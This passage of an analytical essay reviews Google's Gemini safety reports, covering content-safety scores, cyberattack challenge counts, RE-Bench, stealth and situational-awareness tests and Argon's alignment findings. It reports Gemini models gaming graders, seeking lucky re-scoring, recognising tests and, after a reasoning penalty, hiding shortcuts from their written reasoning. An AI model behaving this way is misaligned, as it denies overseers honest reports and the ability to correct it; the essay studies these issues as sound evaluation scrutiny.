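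By the Gemini 3 Pro card of November 2025, Google had also replaced one of the five tests, instruction following, with "unjustified refusals". The new test uses borderline prompts, which a cautious model might refuse although a safe answer exists. It is closer to what users actually complain about, but a higher score is worse, so Gemini 3 Pro's +3.7% is a step back, whereas a similar increase in instruction following would have been an improvement. Google doesn't state the direction in that card, and the description, "ability to respond to borderline prompts", suggests that higher is better. The 2026 Flash cards from July on make the direction clear with a "lower is better" label.

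Some of the text around the scores is out of date. A footnote in the Gemini 3 Pro card refers to earlier versions of the 2.5 Flash-Lite card and describes the types of test as unchanged. In the 3.8 Flash card, a footnote describes the tone score as a comparison with Gemini 3 Flash, but the table above it uses 3.7 Flash. These errors are small, but readers need to know the baseline to interpret a relative score.

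The first 90 pages of Google DeepMind's long safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), have no heading that mentions content safety, tone or refusals. Google has normally put automated scores for these in the model card, and it issued a separate model card for Argon.

### When violations went up

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the largest increases in the table. Its violations rose by 8.7 points on text and 12.9 points on images compared with 2.0 Flash. Google DeepMind reports smaller increases for the April 2025 preview, 4.1 and 9.6 points on the same tests, so the version that Google declared ready for full release in June did worse than the preview on both.

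Google attributes the losses to having trained the 2.5 models to follow instructions better and to answer prompts that older models had wrongly refused. The instruction-following score did rise by 33.5 points. Google staff also reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or "not egregious". The "not egregious" cases mostly involved prompts that explicitly asked for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work, such as historical fiction.

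This explanation is plausible. A novelist writing about a lynch mob needs hateful dialogue, and a model that always refuses to write it is a poor tool. But Google doesn't define "egregious" in the card, or say how many answers the staff read and how many were false positives. If grader mistakes account for much of a 12.9-point rise, they could also account for some of the falls, and the cards describe a manual check only of the results that got worse.

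### The case for relative scores

There are good reasons to use relative scores, although Google doesn't argue for them in the cards. If a grader wrongly flagged 5 harmless answers in every 100, it would inflate both models' violation rates by about the same amount, and most of the error would cancel when Google subtracts one rate from the other. The difference can therefore be more trustworthy than either rate. It is also useful to a business that already uses the old model and is deciding whether to upgrade.

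An absolute rate could mislead, too. The test prompts include explicit requests for prohibited content, which most people seldom make. If Google reported a violation rate of 12%, many readers would conclude that one conversation in eight produces a violation. Newspapers would compare the figure with another company's, even though that company's test prompts might be much easier or harder.

The argument that grading errors cancel out holds only if the grader makes the same mistakes on both models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more willing than its predecessor to write edgy fiction, which a grader may wrongly flag. Readers could misread raw scores, but Google could address that with a sentence on how it chose the prompts. It already publishes raw results for its cyberattack tests in the Gemini 3 Pro card, and those are no easier for a layperson to interpret.

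Google could also make relative scores comparable across releases while keeping their advantages. It would need to run one old model on every new version of the tests and publish that comparison next to the one with the latest predecessor. It did something close to this in May 2025, when it rescored the March model on the revised tests.

### Assurance results and hidden prompts

The assurance evaluations, run by staff outside the model team, should be the stronger evidence, but Google gives their results in a sentence or two, without numbers. In April 2025, Google reported "low violation rates" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and an improvement over Gemini 1.5. In May, it reported similarly low rates for the updated preview on child safety, but gave no assurance results for that version on hate speech, dangerous content or the other policies. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google DeepMind reported "similar safety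 performance" to 2.0 Flash.

The Flash result seems inconsistent with the automated scores, which were much worse than those of 2.0 Flash. The hidden prompts may have contained fewer requests for risqué fiction, the human reviewers may have been right that most of the flagged answers were harmless, or "similar" may cover a wide range. A violation rate for each model could have helped readers choose between these explanations.

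Hiding the prompts guards against overfitting and lets Google reuse them on the next model. But it also means that the model team can't study the individual answers that failed, and people outside Google can't judge whether the prompts were difficult. Google could publish the results without revealing the prompts.

The Gemini 3 Pro card replaces the assurance results with human red teaming and drops the mention of hidden prompts. The 3.6 Flash card identifies the red teamers as members of Google's Trust & Safety organisation. Red teaming is better than a fixed list of prompts at discovering new failures, because people can follow up a weakness when they find one. It is less suited to measuring change, since the results depend on who is trying and for how long.

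Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well as 2.5 Pro in this red teaming, and that a wider search beyond its strict policies found "no egregious concerns". It also reports that the model met the "required launch thresholds" for child safety, and says the same of 3.1 Pro and the Flash models from 3.5 to 3.8. This is the only content-safety result in these cards that is measured against a fixed standard rather than an earlier model. The cards don't include the thresholds.

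## Tests of cyberattack ability

Most of Google's published results on cyberattacks are counts, such as 4 challenges solved out of 12, so they are easier to interpret than its relative scores for content safety. Cyberattacks are also the only danger area in which Google has published counts for most generations of Gemini. The counts rise steeply from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 3 Pro. During that time, Google changed the challenges, the software around the model and the definition of the danger level, so the counts show the direction of change much better than its size.

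### How the tests work

Google tests models with capture-the-flag challenges, a format from hacking competitions. The model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". A program called a harness, or scaffolding, runs the model's commands and shows it the results, so the model can plan, try something and change course. The model passes a challenge only if it finds the flag.

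Google's May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers two sets of cybersecurity challenges. Google rates easy challenges at the level of a college student, medium ones at the level of a graduate student and hard ones at the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional. The older set has 76 easy challenges from InterCode-CTF, an academic benchmark, 13 medium ones that Google wrote and 13 hard ones from Hack The Box, a company that offers hacking exercises. The newer set, which Google later named the "key skills" benchmark, has 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard challenges. Its challenges test whether a model can research a target, build tools, use existing tools and stay hidden.

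*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning for the newer set. The Google DeepMind team studied more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical kinds of attack, and looked for the steps that took attackers the most time, effort or expertise. The team argues that AI raises the risk mainly by making those steps quicker or easier.

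The challenges in the newer set come from an outside company, Pattern Labs, and are not public. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen the solutions in training, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Google has released its 13 in-house challenges from the older suite, so anyone can now run them, but newer models may have learned the answers.

The table gives the published counts in the order easy, medium, hard. A dash marks a missing entry.

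| Model and document | Older suite | Key skills benchmark | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Ultra, technical report | In words only | — | — | — |
| 2.0 Flash (experimental), Rodriguez and colleagues | — | 4/8, 4/28, 1/12 | — | — |
| 2.5 Pro (March version), May 2025 card | 75/76, 10/13, 1/13 | 6/8, 11/28, 4/12 | Reached | Not reached |
| 2.5 Pro (May version), May 2025 card | — | 5/8, 13/28, 4/12 | — | Not reached |
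| 2.5 Pro, technical report | 74/76, 11/13, 1/13 | 7/8, 14/28, 6/12 | Reached | Not reached |
| 3 Pro, FSF report | Retired | 11/12 hard, plus 0/13 on a new, harder set | Reached | Not reached |
| 3.1 Pro, card | — | In words only | Reached | Not reached |
| 4 Argon, safety report | — | — | — | Not ruled out |

### Gemini 1.0 and 1.5

A later version of *Gemini*, the 1.0 technical report, briefly describes cyberattack tests of Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra and the consumer product Gemini Advanced. The Gemini Team gave the models a command line and a range of capture-the-flag challenges. Ultra and Advanced could solve various entry-level challenges, but every model struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning. The team also tested whether the models could find vulnerabilities in source code and recognise which software changes were security fixes, and accuracy on both tasks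 was "notably low".

The report gives no counts for its cyber results, so a reader can't use it to check these statements. The team promised more detail in a companion paper, which Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. Their tests included InterCode-CTF challenges for three sizes of Gemini 1.0. According to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), the models did poorly, and Ultra did only marginally better than Lemur-70B-Chat, an open-source model from Salesforce. Attackers therefore had little to gain from Gemini on this kind of task, since they could get nearly the same ability from a model that Google did not control.

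Google published scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro in the 1.5 technical report. When it showed those scores again in May 2025, it added a footnote saying that 1.5 Pro's performance had "since increased significantly". Google thought the likely causes were better post-training (the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour) and better scaffolding.

This footnote matters for every score in the series because a capture-the-flag result measures a model together with the software around it, and that software keeps improving after the report comes out. A low score therefore shows what Google's testers could get out of the model at the time, and someone with better tools may get more. Readers of the 1.5 report had no way to tell how much the scores would rise with better tools.

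According to the same footnote, Google reduced the number of InterCode-CTF challenges from 81 to 76 by removing five that need internet access, which it did not allow in these tests for security reasons. The effect on the scores is small. A model that had solved 40 of the 81 challenges (49%) would now score 53% if it had solved none of the five and 46% if it had solved them all. The change in scaffolding probably distorts comparisons with Gemini 1.5 much more, though Google does not separate its effect from that of the extra training.

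### The alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The evidence in the May card supports Google's verdict on the autonomy CCL better than its verdict on the uplift CCL. On autonomy, Google reasons that a model cannot fully automate attacks on poorly defended organisations if it does poorly on the older suite. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only one of the 13 hard challenges, and Google considers its hardest challenges to be the ones that are as difficult as real attacks.

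That argument fits the counts, but it is open to question. The model solved 10 of the 13 medium challenges, and breaking into a badly defended organisation may not take the skill of an experienced professional. Google doesn't explain in the card why it considers only the hardest challenges realistic for weak targets.

Google uses the newer benchmark as a stand-in for uplift, the tenfold cut in attackers' costs. The March version of the model solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, and Google concluded that it had passed the alert threshold but not the CCL. Google thought revisions "in the next few months" could reach the CCL.

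Readers have to trust Google's judgement that 4 out of 12 is far enough below the CCL, because Google does not say how many solved challenges correspond to a tenfold fall in cost, or which score triggers the alert. The alert is fairly credible, because a company gains little by announcing that its model is closer to a danger level than expected.

Google also writes in the card that the newer benchmark has 50 challenges, but the totals in the results add up to 48. The other two appear in Rodriguez and colleagues' list under the label "Strawman", and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved both. Google gives the number as 48 in the technical report on the 2.5 models and as 50 again in the Gemini 3 Pro report.

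Google retested the May version of 2.5 Pro on the newer benchmark only. The May version solved one fewer easy challenge than the March version, two more medium ones, and the same number of hard ones. Differences this small between similar models are probably due to chance.

### The same model in the technical report

The December 2025 version of the 2.5 technical report gives another set of results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the older suite, the model again solved 86 of 102 challenges, with one fewer easy challenge and one more medium one. On the newer benchmark, it solved 27 of 48 challenges, up from 21 for the March version, and 6 hard challenges instead of 4. Google calls this a "surprisingly high aptitude" for professional-level challenges.

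It isn't clear which release of 2.5 Pro produced the new counts. The results table covers versions "up to" 5 June, but the text gives the date as 17 June. In May, Google wrote that the model struggled with "most" of the hard challenges, and in the technical report it changed this to "many". The verdict stayed the same, although the model had solved 50% more of the hard challenges than before.

Google also says in the technical report that it needed a new benchmark because the existing tests showed little difference between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. InterCode-CTF and the in-house challenges had become too easy, while the Hack The Box challenges were still too hard. The comparison with 2.0 Pro on the new benchmark is still imperfect, because Google left out that model's results on five challenges.

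Google states in the technical report how many times the model tried each challenge and what counted as a success, which makes the results easier to check than those in the cyber section of the May card, where it gave neither. It explains how it got from these counts to the CCL verdict no more clearly than in the card.

### One success is enough

Google counts a challenge as solved if the model finds the flag in at least one attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts would have an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts, 64% in 50, 87% in 100 and 98% in 200. The same model can therefore get very different scores depending on the number of attempts.

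Google has varied widely the number of attempts it gives each model at a challenge. In the technical report, it gave 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge in the key skills benchmark and the other models only 10 to 30. The extra attempts may explain part of 2.5 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.0. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google lists 100 attempts for 2.5 Pro, 200 for 2.5 Flash and 75 for 3 Pro, and says it raised the number for newer models to detect rare successes.

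Counting a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds is reasonable for a safety test, since an attacker can also try repeatedly. A model that breaks into a server once in 50 attempts may still be dangerous if an attacker can make many attempts unnoticed. But this count doesn't measure how reliable the model is. In another version of the paper on the key skills benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of 50 challenges (24%), but only 209 of its 1,270 attempts succeeded (16%). That version also breaks down the solved challenges differently from the version in the table, listing six easy ones and no hard ones.

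Google's danger levels concern the cost of attacks, which depends on how reliably a model succeeds. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how long a model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds and how easily it can repeat the task against many targets. They would combine these measurements into a "cost differential score" for each model. Google has not published this score for 2.5 Pro or 3 Pro. Publishing even the success rate per attempt would help readers distinguish a model that solves a hard challenge nearly every time from one that solved it once in 100 tries.

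### Gemini 3 Pro and the harder benchmark

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in November 2025, compared with 6 for the 2.5 models. In the framework report, Google retired the older suite because it added little to the key skills results. Google also introduced 13 new challenges, called v2, and renamed the existing key skills set v1. Each v1 challenge tests a single difficult step, while each v2 challenge simulates a whole attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the v2 challenges from beginning to end.

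The model found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 challenges it solved. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier, and counted both challenges as solved. Without those two solutions, the score would be 9 out of 12, still well above that of 2.5 Pro. These documents rarely disclose enough for readers to redo a count under a stricter rule.

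Extra attempts cannot explain the improvement, because Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts per challenge (75) than 2.5 Pro (100). Better tools could explain some of it, since only Gemini 3 Pro received a web search tool, a tool for reading long files and a Python tool on Windows machines. It could also take more steps in each attempt. Google warns that these differences rule out an "apples-to-apples" comparison and says it prioritizes measuring the newest model accurately over keeping the tests the same.

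That is the right priority for a release decision, because testing a new model without useful tools would make it look safer than it is. But Google could also have run 2.5 Pro with the new tools, at least on the 12 hard challenges, to show how much of the rise from 6 to 11 came from the model.

Google relied on the v2 result to conclude that the model had not reached the CCL. The company gave good reasons for building harder tests. A model that solves 11 of 12 challenges is close to the maximum score, and a real attack requires linking many steps together. Google had also begun the new set before the old one ran out of unsolved challenges.

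A score of 0 out of 13 is better evidence about autonomy than about uplift, and by November 2025 the only cyber CCL was for uplift. A model that completes four stages of an attack and fails at the fifth gets no credit on v2, yet it could save a skilled attacker most of the work. Google similarly wrote in May 2025 that its older challenges couldn't rule out uplift because people might still benefit in phases the tests did not cover. The v1 challenges measure help with single steps more directly, and Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them.

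The v2 result still matters because, if every attack needs a professional to get past the hardest stage, the savings may be modest and attackers without such skills may fail. Readers would need to see how far the model got in each challenge to judge this, but Google published no partial scores. It called the results preliminary and said it hoped to report more later.

Google based its final verdict on expert judgement. To estimate costs, it studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked one or two specialists per attack what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. Google used these unpublished estimates to interpret the test results. Readers can therefore see why Google thought 3 Pro fell short of the CCL, but they can't reproduce the calculation or see how close the model came.

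In the spring of 2025, Google warned that a model might reach the CCL within months. Six months later, Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, did not reach it, but Google had by then removed the tenfold cost reduction from the definition. Google did not report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have met the old definition, so it is impossible to tell whether the warning came true.

### The verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro

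In the February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google says that the model has greater cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro and remains above the alert threshold but does not reach the CCL. Google gives no counts with this finding and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail.

That report doesn't settle the matter. Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 11 of the 12 hard v1 challenges, so 3.1 Pro could solve at most one more. The increase may instead have been in how reliably it solved them, or on v2, where completing even one or two whole attacks would have been a meaningful change from the November results. Google doesn't say which test results improved, and this verdict is the hardest to check of those made since it introduced its CCLs.

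Google reports one finding about cost, from a test of 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power for each answer. Accounting for the cost of that computing, the model did "considerably worse" with Deep Think, and even with a large amount of extra computing, the results did not suggest a higher level of ability. This suggests that the ordinary mode would be more economical for an attacker. It also shows that Google had measured cost in some form, so it could have published the figures.

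Google DeepMind published no separate report on 3.1 Pro in the following months. In July 2026, its *Frontier safety* page still listed only Gemini 3 Pro under safety reports. Google was publishing less about the abilities that made safeguards necessary, but it was strengthening the safeguards themselves, even on a cheaper model. That month it released Gemini 3.6 Flash with "enhanced" safeguards against cyberattacks and CBRN misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026).

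### Argon and its safeguards

For Gemini 4 Argon, Google said it could not rule out that the model had reached the cyber CCL. No earlier Gemini model in the table has that verdict.

"Cannot rule out" could describe a model near the CCL or one far beyond it, so the phrase sets no upper limit on Argon's ability. Google's account of what Argon has done outside the tests gives some idea of that ability. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's claim that the model found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. One discovery isn't a measurement, but it contrasts sharply with Gemini 1.0's "notably low" accuracy at finding vulnerabilities.

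The same ability that helps a defender repair hospital software could help an attacker break into it. The safety of Argon's public version therefore depends much more on its safeguards than it would if Google had judged the model below the CCL.

The safeguards have to separate harmful requests from ordinary security work. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google rules out concrete help with an attack but allows the model to discuss secure programming, analyse publicly known vulnerabilities and answer general questions about offensive security, if the request names no specific target and the answer would be easy to find online. Google judged that these safeguards "substantially" reduced the risk but gave no figure.

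Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes two tests of the cyber safeguards in about a page each. One tests coverage, which is whether the safeguards respond to the full range of misuse they are supposed to stop. The other tests robustness, which is whether they still work when someone tries to get around them.

A safeguard can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a filter might recognise every kind of direct request for help with an attack but miss disguised ones. Robustness matters more for Argon than for earlier models because a fully successful jailbreak would give any subscriber much the same hacking ability as the vetted defenders have.

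## Tests of AI research ability and of misaligned behaviour

Cyberattack tests measure how much a model could help a human attacker. Google also tests for dangers that come from the model itself. A model could speed up AI research until people lose oversight of it, or act on aims its developers never intended.

Capability tests measure whether a model can do something when testers ask for it and supply good tools, while tests of tendency, which Google calls "propensity", measure whether the model does it unasked. From Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, most of the results in this area from Google's own staff concern capability. Tendency became a major subject only with Gemini 4 Argon.

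### Self-proliferation and self-reasoning

The later version of the Gemini 1.0 technical report describes tests of self-proliferation, a model's ability to acquire resources such as money and computing power and keep itself running without human help. The Gemini Team built software agents on Gemini Pro and Ultra and gave them tasks relevant to gaining resources and improving themselves. The agents did not come close to succeeding at most of the tasks. The team also tested self-reasoning, a model's ability to reason about the system it runs on and change that system when doing so would help it. Without hints, the models generally failed to notice opportunities to do this.

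Google also tested Gemini 1.5 for self-reasoning and self-proliferation. It later continued the self-reasoning work under the name "situational awareness". Self-proliferation was among the first dangers Google tested for, but it was not one of the four risk areas in the framework that governed the Gemini 2.5 tests. Google reported no separate result for it in the May 2025 card for 2.5 Pro, the Gemini 3 Pro framework report or the 3.1 Pro card, so readers can't tell how far this ability has grown since the first two generations.

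### Why AI research counts as a danger

From Gemini 2.5 on, Google has tested how well its models do AI research. The Gemini 3 Pro report lists four ways this ability could lead to severe harm. Malicious groups could develop dangerous AI more easily. Companies could come to depend on AI assistants that subtly subvert the systems they help to build. A country or company that automated research first could gain a destabilising amount of power. AI could also advance too fast for human oversight and institutions to keep up.

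Google did not try to estimate how likely or how damaging any of these outcomes would be, because it considered them too abstract and uncertain, with no historical data. It set its two CCLs by overall judgement instead. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully replace any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. It reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

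The acceleration level is unusual because it concerns whether a model has already sped up research. Showing this requires evidence from actual research, since a test can show only that a model could speed it up. In 2025, Google used one benchmark to stand in for both levels.

### RE-Bench and the two figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The benchmark is RE-Bench, short for Research Engineering Benchmark, which METR published in 2024. It has seven machine-learning tasks that each take a human practitioner several hours. In one, the model has to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model, without changing the resulting model. Google ran only five of the tasks because the other two need internet access. It also warns that its scores aren't precisely comparable with METR's, because it ran the tests on different infrastructure.

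A score of 1 matches a good human-written solution to the task. In the results table of the May 2025 card, Google gives the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 0.73. A few pages later, it writes that the same version achieves "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance".

According to a note at the end of the section, Google corrected the table entry and a chart by recalculating them with METR's methodology. The note doesn't mention the sentence with the lower figure, which is probably left over from before the correction.

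Under METR's method, a model is scored on its best attempt at each task. According to Google's Gemini 3 Pro report, the model has 32 hours per task, divided into 16 two-hour attempts. To estimate the best score reliably, Google ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew random samples of 16 and recorded the highest score in each sample.

This can change a score greatly. A model that scores 0.2 in 15 attempts and 0.9 in the sixteenth has an average of 0.24 but a best score of 0.9. The old figure of 10–30% probably described typical attempts, since Google refers in the same section to the model's "poor median performance" compared with experts.

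The baselines also differ. According to the caption of the card's chart, human experts do better than the reference solution, so a score of 0.73 is less than 73% of expert performance. But this can't easily explain the whole gap, because experts would need to average about 2.4 for 0.73 to equal even 30% of their performance.

As with the hacking challenges, counting the best attempt makes sense for a safety test, but only if a laboratory could tell which attempt was best. In one task, the Scaling Law Experiment, the model cannot see its scores, so Google makes an exception and uses the average of all attempts.

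Google did not revise its safety argument to fit the new score. It had no dedicated test for the level concerning faster AI progress, and concluded from the poor median score of 0.73 that the model had "likely" not reached it. The median matters little to a lab that can make 16 attempts and keep the best, so it supports this conclusion less than Google implied. The conclusion was still reasonable, because the benchmark covers only a small part of what AI researchers do.

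The card also describes one of the model's better attempts at a task, which was to build a language model without basic operations such as division. Gemini 2.5 Pro borrowed an idea from MLP-Mixer, a design published in 2021. Google calls this a "non-trivial insight" and attributes it to the model's wide knowledge of the research literature, which Google believes substituted for creativity.

### Scores above the human solution

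In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google writes that the model did better than the 2.5 models on RE-Bench but that its overall score was "substantially below the alert threshold". Google does not state the overall score, but a chart of results by task shows that Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled the older models' scores on two tasks and about matched them on the rest.

Google published that number three months later, as a comparison in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports an average of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode. Gemini 3 Pro had therefore slightly outperformed the human-written solutions on average, though few readers would have guessed this from the November wording.

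Google has not published the alert threshold for AI research in any of these documents. It must have been well above 1.04 in November 2025 and above 1.27 in February 2026, unless Google judged the results by something other than the average. A high threshold is defensible, because a model could do very well on RE-Bench and still be unable to replace a research team. The benchmark's tasks take hours, have clear goals and are scored automatically, whereas a research team spends months on problems that it first has to find.

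This argument differs from the one Google made for Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it inferred from a low score that the model lacked the ability. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google still writes that a model is unlikely to speed up AI progress much "so long as performance on this benchmark remains low". Once the average score is above that of the human solution, the conclusion depends on how far Google judges the benchmark to be from real research, and Google says little about how it made that judgement.

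The 3.1 Pro card also gives a result for one task, speeding up a fine-tuning program. The model cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google describes this as double the human baseline score. The model's program does run twice as fast as the human one, but the difference in time saved is smaller, 253 seconds against 206. Google gives no results for the other tasks.

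### Stealth and situational awareness

Google's main tests for misalignment also measure capability. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They are concerned with scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues an objective that its developers did not intend. Scheming could be very hard to detect, so they look for abilities that a model would need to do it successfully.

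The team tests two of these abilities, stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting the model is running in. The team argues that a model lacking either one can't do severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims. Google published the following counts of solved challenges.

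| Model | Stealth | Situational awareness | Google's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro (March version) | 2 of 5 | 2 of 11 | CCLs not reached |
| 3 Pro | 1 of 4 | 3 of 11 | CCLs not reached |
| 3.1 Pro | No count, "similarly to Gemini 3 Pro" | No count, "stronger than Gemini 3 Pro" | Alert threshold and CCLs not reached |

The stealth scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are hard to compare because the number of challenges changed. Google mentions five stealth challenges in one part of the Gemini 3 Pro report and four in another, without explaining the difference. It does say that 3 Pro often scored lower than 2.5 Pro, which is a little surprising because 3 Pro was much better at hacking and somewhat better at AI research. Either stealth doesn't improve along with general ability, or there were too few challenges to show an improvement.

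According to Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. It stayed below the alert threshold because its results on the other challenges were uneven. Google gives no total, so outside readers cannot compare its result with its predecessor's 3 out of 11.

In only three months, performance on three challenges rose from unreliable to nearly perfect, which is not the smooth growth that Google's alert thresholds assume. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google writes that a model would need only "basic" situational awareness to cause severe harm, but would have to match the most capable humans at stealth. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be close to the first requirement. If so, its weak stealth is now the better reason to think it safe, and Google describes that result in a single sentence of the card.

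Another weakness of the argument from inability is that a model may fail a test only because the test was poor or the model did not try. Outside researchers have since reviewed the safety case that Google DeepMind built on these abilities.

### What the transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro showed

A model could fail a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters most in tests for misalignment, because a model with hidden aims would have a reason to look less capable than it is. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran automated checks for sandbagging in every risk area. In the tests of AI research and misalignment, its staff also read transcripts.

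They found no sandbagging, but they did find some transcripts in which the model showed it knew it was in an artificial setting. They also found at least one case in material from the model's training in which it suspected a test. When a training task seemed contradictory or impossible, the model sometimes expressed frustration in its written reasoning, in one case writing "My trust in reality is fading". Google notes that awareness of oversight during training may make sandbagging more likely.

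The transcripts also contain a small example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. On RE-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro planned to have its work scored again in the hope of a lucky result. Google had used AI to help check Gemini 2.5 Pro's test runs for obvious cheating and found none. It had also examined how the best RE-Bench attempts earned their scores. Without such checks, a high score means little, because a benchmark that counts the best attempt rewards luck and cheating as well as skill.

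These observations are evidence about how Gemini tends to behave, though Google collected them mainly to check its capability tests. They are anecdotal, since Google quotes examples but doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred. Outside testers ran the dedicated tests of whether Gemini 3 Pro deceives people or sabotages research when it has the opportunity.

Most of this work depends on reading the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers. Google therefore measured whether that text is legible in the Gemini 3 Pro report. It found that 99.98% of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. Neither figure was lower than for the previous generation.

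Legible reasoning can still leave something out. Google also cited the model's training as a reason to trust its reasoning. Apart from a penalty for length and "some minor exceptions", the training rewards did not depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google argued that the model therefore had little incentive to write thoughts that looked good but hid their true meaning.

### The broader assessments of Argon

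Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon covers AI research and misalignment together under the heading of loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The report has six pages on the CCLs and TCLs, followed by three broader assessments that earlier Gemini reports did not have as separate parts.

The first concerns the automation of AI research. Google reports no significant "end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and says some components of the work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". The acceleration level concerns whether AI progress has actually sped up, and these findings address that more directly than a benchmark does.

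The two findings are compatible because large gains on individual tasks can go along with modest gains overall when other parts of the process stay slow. If AI made half of all research work ten times faster and left the other half unchanged, a project that used to take 100 days would take 55, a speedup of about 1.8 times. If AI did the same for only a fifth of the work, the project would take 82 days. The finding of modest overall gains could become outdated, since automating the remaining slow steps would have a much larger effect than automating the first ones did.

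The second assessment covers the risk of loss of control as a whole in about 11 pages, three of them on key assumptions. The Gemini 3 Pro report does not list key assumptions. Stating them is useful because the case for safety can fail even if the test results are correct. For example, a low stealth score would no longer be reassuring if serious sabotage turned out not to require stealth.

The third is the alignment assessment, which examines how the model behaves, starting with specification gaming, cheating and overreach. It expanded Google's own account of misalignment to cover what the model tends to do as well as what it can do.

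| Document | Capability | Tendency |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro card, May 2025 | RE-Bench, stealth, situational awareness | Checks for cheating in test runs |
| 3 Pro FSF report | The same three tests | Transcript examples from Google, dedicated tests by outsiders |
| 3.1 Pro card | The same three tests, with few figures | None |
| Argon documents | CCL and TCL assessments | Alignment assessment, tests of sabotage, a review of training |

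The shift was becoming necessary because rising scores on stealth and research tasks weaken the argument that a model couldn't do much harm even if its aims were bad. Developers then need evidence that the model does not try to cause harm, or that safeguards would contain it if it did.

Tests of a model's tendency to misbehave are harder to interpret than capability tests, which have a clear measure of success, such as a faster program. A tendency test that finds no misbehaviour shows only that the model behaved well in the situations the testers thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave better there than elsewhere. The examples from Gemini 3 Pro make this a practical concern.

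### Sabotage, grading and the accidental penalty

In their blog post on Argon's safety, Dragan and Popa report that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to. They also report that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading, seeking a high mark by means other than doing the task well.

The second finding is arguably more informative, even though the cases were rare, because the attempts to game the grading arose in ordinary training, whereas Google staged the sabotage tests. Training also makes a model more likely to repeat a trick that fools the grader, so a rare habit can become common unless someone notices it. Google had already written in the Gemini 3 Pro report that training transcripts were a particularly good place to look for such behaviour.

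Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model only for taking shortcuts, but an error applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model could avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. A penalty on the text rewards both equally, and the second is often easier to learn because the model keeps the benefit of the shortcut. Someone monitoring only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though concealment more than tripled.

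The two percentages don't show whether shortcuts became more or less common overall, because one is a fall relative to the earlier level and the other is a share. The evidence also comes from a single accident, and another model or a weaker penalty might give different numbers. Still, the Gemini documents rarely include measured results about failures in Google's own training, and Google cites this one as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

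The finding also matters for the legibility scores for Gemini 3 Pro. Those scores could stay near 100% while the model hid what it was doing, because reasoning that omits a shortcut can still be perfectly comprehensible and even explain most of the answer. Google's better evidence for that model was its account of the training, but Google did not specify the "minor exceptions" it mentioned there. The accident gives readers more reason to want to know what they were.

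## Expert judgement on weapons risks and human studies of manipulation

Google relies largely on people to assess whether its models could help with weapons of mass destruction or manipulate people. Both dangers are harder to score than a hacking challenge, in which the model either finds the flag or doesn't. Nobody can let a volunteer follow a model's instructions to the end to see whether a weapon works, so specialists judge what the model knows about weapons. Manipulation depends on how a person reacts, so volunteers talk to a model that is trying to change their minds.

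### Multiple-choice tests of weapons knowledge

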